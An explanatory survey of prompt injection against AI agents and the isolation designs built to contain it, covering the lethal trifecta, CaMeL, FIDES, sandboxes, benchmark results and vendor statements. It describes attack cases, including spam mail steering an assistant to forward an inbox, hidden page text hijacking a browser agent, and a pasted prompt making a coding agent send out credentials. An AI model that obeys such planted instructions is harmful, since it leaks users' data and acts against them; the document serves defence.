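# Isolation architectures in shipped AI agent products, 2024 to 2026

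## What is prompt injection, and what counts as isolating an agent from it?

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model (LLM), a program that takes in text and generates more text. The attacker plants instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. The attack is most dangerous against agents, which are LLMs that take actions through tools such as a browser, an email account, or a shell (a command line for running software). An agent that follows planted instructions may forward someone's mailbox, while a chatbot would only give a bad answer.

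### The agent loop

People disputed the meaning of "agent" for years. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) defines an agent as a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. *Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes agents in much the same way.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits the agent loop into six steps. The agent receives instructions from its developer (the system prompt) and a request from its user. It may then look up background documents, and it may reason in writing about what to do next. It generates a tool call, which names a tool and fills in details such as the recipient and body of an email. Ordinary software executes the call. The result is added as text to everything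 the model has read so far, and the loop repeats.

That returning text is the weak point because an agent puts all its input into one running text, the context, whereas a conventional program has separate channels for different kinds of input. Developers insert markers to divide instructions from data, but, as Wang and colleagues point out, the model still processes the whole context as a single sequence. It can therefore treat a stranger's text as if it came from the user.

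Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which text from a web form runs as a command on the site's database. Databases can prevent this with parameterised queries, which ensure that the engine never interprets a supplied value as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that language models may never have an equivalent defence. A model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), with no internal distinction between data and instructions.

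Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot, whose user asks it to summarize unread mail. One message is spam and contains a passage telling the assistant to gather the private contents of the inbox and forward them to the sender. The mail tool returns that passage with the rest of the mail, which places it in the model's context alongside the user's request. The model's next tool call may then follow the spammer's instructions. The attacker needs no password and no bug in the mail software, because Email-Bot already has permission to read and send mail.

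In indirect prompt injection, the injected instructions arrive through content that the agent fetches. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, where text on a web page, even text invisible to human visitors, could steer the assistant. The paper also anticipated most later concerns, including data theft, false summaries, and messages that spread from one mail assistant to the next like a worm.

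In direct prompt injection, the instructions come through the user's own message. The user may be the attacker, or may have pasted in text without reading it closely. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 internal exercise in which a researcher persuaded an employee to run a ready-made prompt in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt contained routine steps, with an instruction hidden among them to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. Either way, prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, in which a user talks a model out of its own content rules. Willison (2025) complains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that developers who confuse the two dismiss prompt injection as someone else's problem.

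One reason an agent can't simply filter out prompt injections is that the same words can be an attack in one context and legitimate in another, so a filter that examines only the text lacks the information to decide. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document with a line asking the reader to send a finished report to a certain address. That line is content to describe if the user wants a summary, but a legitimate order if the user has asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions. Who wrote the text matters too, since a request for confidential figures may be fine from a colleague and an attack from anyone else.

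### The lethal trifecta

Willison traces data theft to a combination of three capabilities, which he calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content (anything an outsider could have written), and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, find something worth stealing, and send it out (exfiltration).

The theft fails if any one of the three is missing, regardless of what the model treats as a legitimate instruction. In Meta's Email-Bot example, the spammer's instructions never reach the context if the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders. If it has no access to a real inbox, it has nothing worth sending. If it can write only to trusted recipients, it can't send the stolen text to the spammer.

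Stopping an agent from sending data out is difficult because many channels besides email can carry it. Willison counts any web request, including one that loads an image, and even a link that the user might click. He still thinks this is the capability to target, and in *OpenAI Help* (Willison, 2026) he calls it by far the easiest of the three to restrict without making the system much less useful.

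Many harmful prompt injections don't steal data. A hijacked email assistant could delete an urgent message, or write to a colleague in the user's name asking them to approve something they shouldn't. Both examples come from the email assistant threat model in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025). In November 2025, Willison acknowledged that the trifecta "only covers the risk of data exfiltration" and welcomed Meta's attempt to fill that gap.

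Meta's rule widens external communication to include changing state, meaning any action that alters something, such as a purchase or a deletion. Until someone can detect injections reliably, an agent may combine at most two of three properties in one session: untrusted input, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the power to change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as a human who approves its actions. Protection then depends heavily on that supervision. Meta describes the reduction in risk as deterministic, but concedes that a user may blindly confirm a warning. The rule also doesn't address lesser consequences, such as misinformation in the agent's answer.

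### Deterministic and probabilistic controls

A deterministic control is a rule that ordinary code enforces, so its outcome does not depend on a model's judgement. If a program blocks every connection to addresses outside a list, no wording in an email will change that. A probabilistic control lowers the chance that an attack works. Examples include training and the use of a classifier, a model that labels text or actions as suspicious.

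Anthropic reports that on a test by the security company Gray Swan, attacks on its Claude Opus 4.7 model succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and around 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. The larger figure matters more when an attacker can send a hundred emails. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, calls 99% detection a failing grade in application security because adversaries will look for the remaining 1%. This seems right as an argument against relying on detection alone, but it is a weaker argument against using detection at all, since detection still stops a great many attempts.

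Deterministic does not mean safe, either. Code will enforce a badly chosen rule just as faithfully as a good one.

### Five families of defence

Wang and colleagues classify defences by whether they act on the text, the model, or the execution of actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues divide them into model-level, user-level and system-level measures, and put detection filters in the system group while acknowledging that filters offer no guarantee. For comparing products, it is more useful to group defences by which protections still hold after the model has followed an injected instruction, which gives five families.

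Model-level defences are training, system prompts and classifiers. They do not limit the damage from an attack they miss. A separate classifier that examines the agent's next action gives another chance to catch the attack, because the attacker then has to deceive two models. If the attacker deceives both, there is still no fixed limit on the damage.

Confirmation prompts ask the user to approve an action before the agent takes it. Code can guarantee that an email isn't sent until the user clicks, but the protection depends on the user reading it first. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved roughly 93% of permission requests, and that the more requests people saw, the less attention they paid to each. Even a careful reader can miss an attack, because an injection could hide private data in a draft reply using invisible characters, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note. They add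 that reviewing a draft is much harder through a voice interface than on a desktop.

Restricted modes take capabilities away for a session. In logged-out mode, a browser agent works without the user's signed-in accounts, so a hijacked agent has no access to their mailbox or bank account. It can still misreport what it read or pass along whatever the user typed into the request. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which reached personal accounts in June 2026, instead limits the outbound network requests that could carry data to an attacker. Willison quotes OpenAI as saying that an injection in a cached page or an uploaded file could still affect the behaviour or accuracy of a response.

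Sandboxes confine the agent, or the code it runs, behind an operating-system boundary, in a container or in a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside the real one). An egress limit also restricts which network destinations the agent can reach. Claude Code's sandbox, for instance, lets the agent read files but write only inside its workspace, and denies network access by default. A successful injection exposes only what is inside the boundary. Anthropic says that in Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, a compromised model could still damage the folder the user has shared with it.

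The last family restricts what untrusted text can influence. In a quarantine design, a model without tools reads the untrusted content, while a separate model that never receives it chooses the actions. Willison's Dual LLM pattern of 2023 is the original version. Information-flow control labels each piece of data by trustworthiness and secrecy, and code checks the labels before every action. CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, combines the two. An injection can still corrupt the output of the model that reads it, but it cannot add a step to the plan, and a label check can stop private data from going to an unapproved recipient.

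Injected text can still make an agent report false information. Chang and colleagues describe a $500 invoice containing an instruction to report a total of $50. The user asked for a summary and gets one, so a check on the sequence of actions finds nothing wrong. They also warn that if an agent saves an attacker's rule to memory, the rule may be treated as trusted guidance in a later session because the label marking it as untrusted has been lost.

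These designs are also awkward when the user wants the agent to act on what it finds, such as a configuration file or setup steps. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences of various kinds and found none that combined high trustworthiness, high usefulness and low delay. Many had looked effective on earlier tests because those tests rarely required the agent to follow instructions from its environment.

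### Four adoption levels

A defence that exists somewhere in a product may protect nearly everyone who uses it or almost nobody. Four grades capture the difference:

- On by default: users get the control without changing a setting.
- Optional: the control is a supported part of the product, but a user or administrator has to turn it on.
- Experimental: people outside the company can try it, as a preview or as sample code, but the company does not yet offer it as a finished protection.
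- Research only: it exists in papers and prototypes, and no product offers it.

Each grade applies to one control in one product, because a product can have a strong control that is optional and a weaker one that is always on. The virtual machine in which Claude Cowork runs code is on by default. OpenAI deliberately made Lockdown Mode optional. In a comment that Willison reproduces, OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, recommends it for people at elevated risk and says users lose some functionality when it is on. Willison infers that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attempt at data theft.

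### Why a sandbox is not a quarantine design

People use "isolation" for both sandboxes and quarantine designs, and both count as isolation architectures because they set limits outside the model. A sandbox limits what code can reach, while a quarantine design limits what untrusted text can influence. A product can have either without the other, so a single count of "isolated" agents would be misleading.

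Claude Cowork's network rules, for example, permitted traffic to Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the shared folder could make the agent upload other files to an attacker's account on the same service. The sandbox worked as designed, but its rules allowed the upload. Anthropic has since restricted that route to requests carrying the session's own credentials, and now treats approving a domain as granting access to every function available there. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that an injected prompt can likewise send out sensitive data in a plausible message if the sandbox permits email. Checking where the data came from might catch leaks like these that a destination check misses.

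A sandbox can also stop attacks that a quarantine design would miss. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, the employee entered the malicious instructions. A quarantine design treats the user's request as trusted and plans from it, so the plan would have included the credential theft. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment could have prevented the theft, with network rules to block the transmission and file boundaries to keep the credentials out of reach. Sandboxes also contain damage that involves no attacker, such as a destructive command that the model generates by mistake.

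Beurer-Kellner and colleagues distinguish the two for similar reasons. They recommend sandboxing as good practice for every agent and reserve the term "design pattern" for structures that separate untrusted data from the agent's choice of actions. One of their case studies, an assistant that answers questions from a company database, needs both. Keeping database contents away from the model prevents an injection in a record from steering it. Sandboxing the code the model writes stops that code from damaging the company's live systems, though the answers could still leak information.

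How much each one matters depends on where the agent can do harm. For a coding agent, much of the danger comes from its access to files and credentials on the machine, which a sandbox can block. Email-Bot could still forward the inbox from inside a flawless virtual machine, because its user installed it to read and send mail.

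## How do the quarantine and information-flow designs from research work?

Willison (2023) set out the original quarantine design in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A privileged model takes the user's request and uses the tools, a quarantined model without tools reads untrusted content, and ordinary software called the controller passes data between them.

Suppose the user wants a summary of the latest email. The privileged model instructs the controller to fetch it, and the controller stores the text under a name such as $VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller puts the text into a prompt for the quarantined model, stores the answer as $VAR2, and reports that the summary is ready. The privileged model, which receives only the two names, instructs the controller to display $VAR2. If the email contains an order to delete the inbox, the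 order reaches the quarantined model, which can't delete anything.

The privileged model may receive an answer from the quarantined model only if code can check it completely, because free text could contain the injection. For example, the answer might have to be one category from a fixed list. Willison called his proposal "pretty bad". He expected it to make assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single bug that leaked untrusted text to the privileged model would undo the protection. An attacker could also use a hijacked summary to persuade the user to copy private data to the attacker's site.

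### CaMeL: checking where each value came from

Two years later, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out another weakness in the pattern. The quarantined model doesn't choose the actions, but its answers fill in their details. If it extracts an email address from a document, anyone who can edit the document can choose the address. The paper's system, CaMeL, records where every value came from and checks that record before using the value. Google later borrowed from CaMeL for Chrome.

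Take the request "find Priya's address in the meeting notes and send her the report". As Willison explains, CaMeL's privileged model sees only the user's words and turns them into a program in a restricted form of Python. For this request, the program might look like this:

```
notes = find_file("meeting notes")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Priya's email address", notes, output=EmailAddress)
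report = find_file("report")
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=report)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program line by line. At the second line, it gives the notes to the quarantined model, which must return text formatted as an email address. The interpreter tags each value with its source and who may read it, and `address` inherits the tags of `notes`. Before running the last line, the interpreter checks a policy, such as a rule that the recipient must be a known contact. If the address passes, the email is sent without interrupting the user. If it fails, the system can ask the user to approve the message.

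Suppose an attacker has edited the notes. The injection can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, which has the right form, but the interpreter holds the email because the recipient is unknown and the address came from an untrusted source. The injection can't add a line that forwards the inbox, because the privileged model has already written the program and never reads the notes. It also can't swap the report for a different file, because the user supplied the file's name.

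This doesn't prevent every problem. If the injection supplies the address of a colleague the policy already allows, the report goes to the wrong person. If Priya is a new contact, her real address triggers the same approval request as the attacker's would, and the user has to spot the difference. An injection can also falsify text, as in the invoice example. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a calendar entry that can't change who receives the user's schedule but can change what the email says.

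The CaMeL paper concedes that users must also specify and maintain the security policies, and that frequent approval requests could wear them down. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he is "deeply nervous" about asking end users to think about such policies.

Most tests of these designs use AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out office, travel, banking and Slack tasks while planted instructions try to divert them. The CaMeL paper says its approach "effectively solves" the benchmark, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits CaMeL with stopping nearly all the attacks at comparable task performance. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports a rerun of CaMeL on the banking tasks that found a much larger loss of task performance. CaMeL succeeded in 66.7% of attempts with one underlying model and 70.8% with another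 when its policy checks were off, but in 37.5% with either model when they were on. The samples were small (48 attempts each), and Garby and colleagues were comparing CaMeL with their own system, but the drop is too large to be noise.

The same reruns suggest that most of the protection comes from the fixed program. Five of 622 completed attack runs succeeded with the policy checks off, and none of 588 did with them on. In 97 of the 144 pairings of task and attack, the attack needed a tool or file that the program for the user's task would never use. The checks stopped only a handful of attacks and reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half, but these figures probably understate their value. AgentDojo's attacks are older than CaMeL, so they weren't written to exploit its weak spot, the values that the quarantined model returns.

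Garby and colleagues also found places where CaMeL failed to track its labels correctly. For example, inserting an untrusted value into longer text could make the result count as trusted. The loop that retries failed programs sits outside the interpreter and can also leak private data. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit, and repeated attempts can reveal more. In response, they designed a small programming language with machine-checked proofs that labels follow the data, although the proofs still depend on a developer labelling the sources correctly.

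### FIDES: labels that spread

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that the company has since brought into its developer tools. FIDES keeps the ordinary agent loop instead of writing a program in advance, and labels everything in the loop, including the conversation.

A label has two parts. Integrity is either trusted or untrusted. Confidentiality is the set of people who may read the data. Whenever the agent derives something from several sources, the result takes the most restrictive combination of their labels:

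- The result is untrusted if any source is untrusted.
- Its permitted readers are those who may read every source, so combining reader sets R₁ and R₂ gives R₁ ∩ R₂.

If Ana, Ben and Cara may read one file, and Ben, Cara and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both. FIDES treats everything in the conversation as having influenced the output, without determining which inputs the model really used.

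Ordinary code then checks each tool call against two basic rules. The agent may take a consequential action only if the decision and its details are based on trusted data. It may send data only to people in that data's reader set. The second rule doesn't prevent an injection, but it limits who a hijacked agent can send data to. Developers can also set rules for individual details, such as requiring a trusted recipient while allowing untrusted text in the message. Under that rule, if outsiders can write to the meeting notes, FIDES would stop the email to Priya for much the same reason as CaMeL.

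When an agent works in a loop, the spread of labels makes the whole conversation untrusted as soon as the model reads one stranger's email, and the first rule forbids any consequential action from then on. FIDES avoids this by hiding data selectively. When a tool returns data, the system compares each field's label with the conversation's label. It shows the model any field that would leave the conversation's label unchanged and replaces the rest with variables. For example, the model might see an email's date but only a variable in place of the body, whereas Willison's pattern would hide both.

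To use a hidden value, the planning model can either open the variable, which makes the conversation untrusted, or ask a quarantined model a question and restrict the form of the answer. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who wants the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. The quarantined model answers yes or no, and the planning model reads that one answer. A second query extracts the date and participants into a variable, which goes straight to the calendar tool. The yes-or-no answer is strictly untrusted, but a policy may accept it because an attacker can do little with a single bit, although they could still invent a meeting.

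With its policy checks on, FIDES allowed no successful injections on AgentDojo. An ordinary agent without checks allowed 152, after Costa and colleagues removed cases that the benchmark scored incorrectly. The table gives the percentage of tasks each GPT-4o agent completed without attacks.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
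| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The paper reports that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent with the same checks but no hiding. The unprotected agent, which most people would otherwise use, completes about 84% of tasks on average, compared with 50% for FIDES. Some of that loss occurred because GPT-4o confused variable names and made unnecessary tool calls. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES's lead over the basic agent with checks grew to 16 points, and its completion rate on the travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%. Better models should therefore recover part of the loss, but they can't complete tasks that the rules forbid.

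### Tasks that depend on untrusted text

The forbidden tasks are mostly those whose next step depends on the content of an untrusted source. Costa and colleagues give the example "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app", where nobody can list the necessary actions before reading the app. A yes-or-no question or a choice from a short menu can handle the simpler cases, but not those where the user wants the agent to follow whatever instructions a document contains. Costa and colleagues class 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks as dependent in this way, compared with about 44% of its banking tasks, which helps explain CaMeL's poor score in the banking reruns.

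A program that tries to anticipate every possibility soon becomes unwieldy. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a whole desktop, where the privileged model has to plan for screens it hasn't seen. The average plan had 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and fewer than four branches on AgentDojo. More than half of the desktop branches depended on a language model's answer, so someone who controls what is on the screen could presumably influence which branch the agent takes, even without adding a new one.

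Garby and colleagues let the program declare that a particular piece of untrusted data now counts as trusted, an exception they call endorsement. The declaration stays visible to anyone who audits the program. Endorsement raised task completion on the banking suite from 62.5% to 75% with one model. Across all the models they tried, two of 1,296 attack runs succeeded, both in a task where the user told the agent to pay a bill according to a file and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels can't determine whether the agent should follow the file in that case, because the user asked it to.

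Another response is to build narrower agents. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models, so they set out six patterns for agents with more limited jobs. In all six, untrusted input must be unable to trigger a consequential action once the agent has taken it in. The strictest pattern lets the model choose from a fixed menu of actions and never shows it the results. A looser one fixes the list of actions before the agent reads any untrusted input. In a third, separate models each read one document and return a tightly limited answer, so a malicious document can affect only its own answer. The fourth and fifth are the Dual LLM pattern and CaMeL's program-writing approach, and the sixth removes the user's prompt from the context before the model writes its reply. The paper's ten case studies show that a pattern's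 usefulness depends on the agent's job. An email assistant loses little from a fixed plan, because strangers' messages should rarely decide what it does. A file-management assistant with a plan limited to finding and moving files could still move sensitive ones to a public drive.

### Extending the labels to shells and browsers

CaMeL and FIDES both assume tools with predictable effects, such as sending an email. Much of the work in 2026 dealt with tools whose effects are less predictable, and it also measured success differently. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) counts how often an agent has to interrupt a person for approval. It found that agents with label tracking needed 1.5 to 2.6 times fewer approvals than a basic agent, at the same task completion rate.

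*FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to the shell, where one command can start other programs, open dozens of files and contact several servers. Nobody can reliably tell from a command's text what it will do, so Flowsh runs each command in a sandbox that records which files it opens and which servers it contacts. The labels of those files and servers combine under the same rule as in FIDES. Flowsh keeps file changes in a temporary layer and applies them only after a check. It checks network requests before they leave, since it can't take back data that a server has already received. It also stores labels with the files, so text from an untrusted download remains untrusted in a later session.

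Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh on 17 office and software tasks that they wrote themselves, and on 19 attacks. They assumed the worst case, in which the attacker dictated the model's output once malicious text reached it. They ran each defence in two modes. In one, an ideal approver rejected every action the attack had influenced and allowed everything else. In the other, nobody was available to approve anything.

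| Defence | Tasks completed with approver | Approvals per completed task | Tasks completed without approver | Attacks that succeeded without approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive sandbox | 96.1% | 6.7 | 94.1% | 100% |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 76.5% | 7.7% |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 47.1% | 0% |
| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 58.8% | 0% |

With an approver, Flowsh comes close to the permissive sandbox and interrupts far less. In 39 of 45 attack runs, its first approval request concerned the attack, which should help users who would otherwise have already clicked through several harmless requests. But real approvers aren't ideal, and Kim and colleagues have not tested whether the information Flowsh provides helps people decide correctly. Flowsh also made tasks take 17–34% longer, and it can't run programs that must stay open in the background, such as servers.

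Without an approver, Flowsh completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data and all six that used untrusted but public data, but only six of the 27 that combined untrusted and private data. Tasks that combine the two already have two parts of Willison's lethal trifecta, so the system has to restrict the third. These tasks are also ordinary work, such as planning a week from chat messages and a calendar.

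Web pages are harder to label than emails, which each have a sender. A shop's page may contain the shop's own text, a stranger's review and the customer's saved card, all from one web address, so someone has to label the parts. In *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026), website operators mark which parts of a page are untrusted or private, and the user keeps a list of operators to trust. The system hides the marked parts from the model and checks each click or form submission against the labels. On 28 interlinked websites that the researchers built and labelled, it blocked every attack and completed 67% to 86% of harmless tasks, depending on the model.

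The real web has no such labels. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) lists label accuracy among the conditions this kind of defence depends on. SPIDES, for example, treats any unmarked element on a site the user trusts as trusted and public. If a trusted shop never labelled its customer reviews, SPIDES would pass them to the agent as trusted text.

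## What have vendors said about whether prompt injection can be solved?

Several of the largest AI companies have said in public that they may never fully solve prompt injection. Readers can take that admission to mean any of three things:

- No model can fully resist injected instructions.
- No system built around such a model can be safe.
- A safe system would do too little to be useful.

A system may be safe even if prompt injection can fool its model. CaMeL and FIDES both assume that an attacker will fool the model, and they still block many of the actions the attacker wants.

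### The public record

In August 2025 the browser company Brave, which was building its own browser agent, published details of a prompt injection attack on Comet, a rival browser from the AI search company Perplexity. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, showed that hidden text in a Reddit comment could let an attacker take over a reader's Perplexity account when the reader asked Comet to summarize the page. Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's data. Chaikin and Sahib called those protections "effectively useless" here, because the agent acts with the user's full privileges on every site they are signed in to. They wanted vendors to build robust defences before releasing powerful agents, and did not suggest that such defences were impossible. By October, Brave was warning that all AI-powered browsers were vulnerable (Fortune, 2025).

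OpenAI launched its own browser, ChatGPT Atlas, in October 2025. The launch post said little about prompt injection, but the company's security chief, Dane Stuckey, soon published a longer account on X. He called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*), which leaves open whether anyone will ever solve it. Stuckey's goal was for people to trust the agent as they would their most "security-aware colleague or friend".

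OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (November 2025) called training models to resist prompt injection a "hard, open problem", because machine learning has long struggled with inputs designed to mislead it. The company expected this work to be ongoing, as it is with online scams, and said it had not yet seen many attackers use the technique.

Three more statements followed in December. On the 8th, Parker (2025), writing on behalf of Google's Chrome security team in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, called prompt injection an "open challenge". Parker said the model that plans the agent's actions is "inherently vulnerable" because it reads web pages. Google's stated aim was to make attacks difficult and costly.

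In guidance that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published on the same day, David C wrote that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be, and called a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its special privileges on the outsider's behalf. Developers can usually fix this flaw in ordinary software, but the NCSC advises organisations to treat the risk from a language model as permanent and to reduce its likelihood and impact.

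Two weeks later, OpenAI made the statement that drew the most attention. It wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that prompt injection resembles online fraud and is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that its nature "makes deterministic security guarantees challenging". The statement accompanied a security update, released after OpenAI's automated red teaming had found a new class of attacks on Atlas.

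In early 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, asked for comments on the security of AI agents. Anthropic and Perplexity both sent replies dated 9 March. Anthropic (2026) wrote that "no model will ever be perfectly robust to all adversarial inputs", and that designs which depend on perfect model behaviour will eventually fail. Perplexity wrote that neither input filters nor model training offers "reliable standalone protection today", and recommended at least one layer of deterministic controls. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted Perplexity's reply for publication as *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, asked NIST to consider funding more research on resistance to injection (*FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security*, 2026).

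Anthropic repeated its position in May, writing that protection in the model layer "will never be 100% effective". In June, Microsoft's *Information-flow control* made the milder claim that "security can't depend solely on probabilistic mitigations". Microsoft also advised developers to assume that an attacker using prompt injection can make an agent do anything a user could ask of it.

OpenAI was much more confident in *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) than in anything it published in 2025, though it did not call the problem solved and said it would keep its layered safeguards and real-time monitoring. It reported that its GPT-5.6 Sol model failed on only 0.05% of the direct injections produced by its automated attacker. The model also scored above 97% on several tests of indirect injection, covering browsing and developer tools, which had become too easy to be informative. A score just above 97% could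 still mean that two or three in a hundred indirect injections succeed, and browser agents encounter this kind of attack.

Nobody appears to have withdrawn the earlier statements. In November, Chang and colleagues still described indirect prompt injection as widely considered the top security threat to agents. On 2 December, Mick McNeil, who runs the smaller vendor Deliverance AI, said that "no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection" (Constantin, 2026, *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*).

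### Who made which claim

| Organisation | No model can fully resist | No system can be safe | Safe systems would do too little |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Says a full solution is unlikely | No, but calls guarantees "challenging" | No, but acknowledges a trade-off |
| Google (Chrome) | Calls the planning model "inherently vulnerable" | No | No, but expects to tune the friction |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | No, but warns that heavy restrictions cost benefits |
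| Microsoft | Says model defences are not enough | No, offers guarantees | No, argues the opposite |
| Perplexity | Says model defences are not enough | Only in the sense that no computer system is perfectly secure | Partly: nobody can yet write complete rules for open-ended agents |
| Brave | No | No | No |
| NCSC | Considers it very possible | No, but some risk always remains | No, but some uses may be unsuitable |

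Anthropic distinguishes most clearly between models and systems. It says that no model will be perfectly robust and describes the agent's environment as "the layer where this reality can be managed". Its goal is an environment in which even a compromised agent "cannot take catastrophic action", though smaller losses could still happen.

OpenAI's wording is harder to classify, since "solved" could refer to the model or to the whole product. Its remark about deterministic guarantees also seems to contradict Microsoft, which says information-flow control produces a system "with guarantees you can audit". The two companies are probably talking about different guarantees. Nobody can promise that a model will ignore injected text or accurately summarize a malicious page, but ordinary code can guarantee that a private file goes only to its permitted readers, as long as the labels are right. Chrome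 has a narrower rule of this kind, which restricts model-generated web addresses to known, public ones. OpenAI's pessimism therefore seems justified about the model's judgement but too broad about what a product can guarantee.

Microsoft, by contrast, is too optimistic. It writes that a rule against letting untrusted data influence consequential actions "closes off prompt injection", but such a rule would not catch the false invoice total, for example. Microsoft was presenting its own prototypes, which gave it a reason to sound optimistic.

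Anthropic argues that if every action needs approval, the person "might as well do the task directly", and that overly restrictive deployment would forgo some of the economic benefits. This is a weaker claim than saying that a safe agent would be useless, which no vendor in this group says. Anthropic was urging a standards agency not to be too prescriptive, so it had some incentive to stress the drawbacks of restrictions, but its argument about approvals is hard to dispute.

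Perplexity gives a more specific reason for doubt. Designs such as CaMeL need someone to define in advance which sequences of actions are legitimate, and Li and colleagues say this "remains an open challenge" when users can ask for anything. They also explain how filtering can make an agent miss a lot of legitimate content. If one page in 10,000 contains an attack and a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless pages, an agent that discards every flagged page will lose about a hundred harmless pages for every page that contains an attack.

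Microsoft disagrees that security has to reduce autonomy. It argues that users already have to approve actions constantly to stay safe, and that labels would let an agent skip most of those approvals. A coding agent that works only on public repositories, or only on private ones, could finish without asking for approval. It would have to stop only if it had read both untrusted text and private code and then tried to post in public. Flowsh's results only partly support this argument, since it needed fewer approvals but also completed fewer tasks than a permissive sandbox.

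Srini Devadas, a computer scientist at MIT, said that a useful assistant needs access to "your data and your privileges", and that if an attacker tricks the assistant, "it is as if you were tricked" (Nolan, 2025, *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks*).

The NCSC goes further than the vendors by advising organisations against some uses of LLMs. If a system cannot tolerate the risk that remains after mitigation, David C writes, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs". For other systems, the guidance recommends deterministic safeguards and repeats a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing text from someone should have no more privileges than that person. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do. The guidance also warns buyers about any product whose maker claims it can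 "stop" prompt injection.

### Is prompt injection like a scam?

In a November 2025 article, OpenAI defined prompt injection as a type of social engineering aimed at conversational AI. Social engineering means manipulating people into handing over information or access, as phishing emails do. In a December article, OpenAI used the comparison to explain why the problem would persist. The comparison is reassuring because people still use the internet even though scams have never gone away.

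The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls this comparison misleading because prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in the models, while phishing exploits human weaknesses such as inattention and time pressure, and training can help people resist it. It argues that the comparison shifts responsibility onto users, or at least makes it seem acceptable for agents to fall for scams because people do. OpenAI's December advice gives some support to this complaint, since it tells users to work in logged-out mode where possible, check confirmation requests carefully and avoid broad instructions.

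An agent also differs from a gullible employee in accountability and speed. Willison would lend a trusted friend a logged-in browser because the friend would face social consequences for abusing it, but an AI system can't be held accountable in that way. Li and colleagues point out that desktop security relies on most users acting in good faith, on audits and penalties deterring many of the others, and on people working fairly slowly. An agent can misuse the same access much faster than a person could.

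OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) offers a better version of the comparison. It describes a customer support worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie or make threats, so its software caps refunds and flags suspicious emails. OpenAI advises developers to ask what controls a human in the same job would have, and to build those. This answers much of The Decoder's criticism, because the employer is responsible for the cap. It also weakens the reply that software, unlike people, accepts hard limits, since employers routinely impose hard limits on people.

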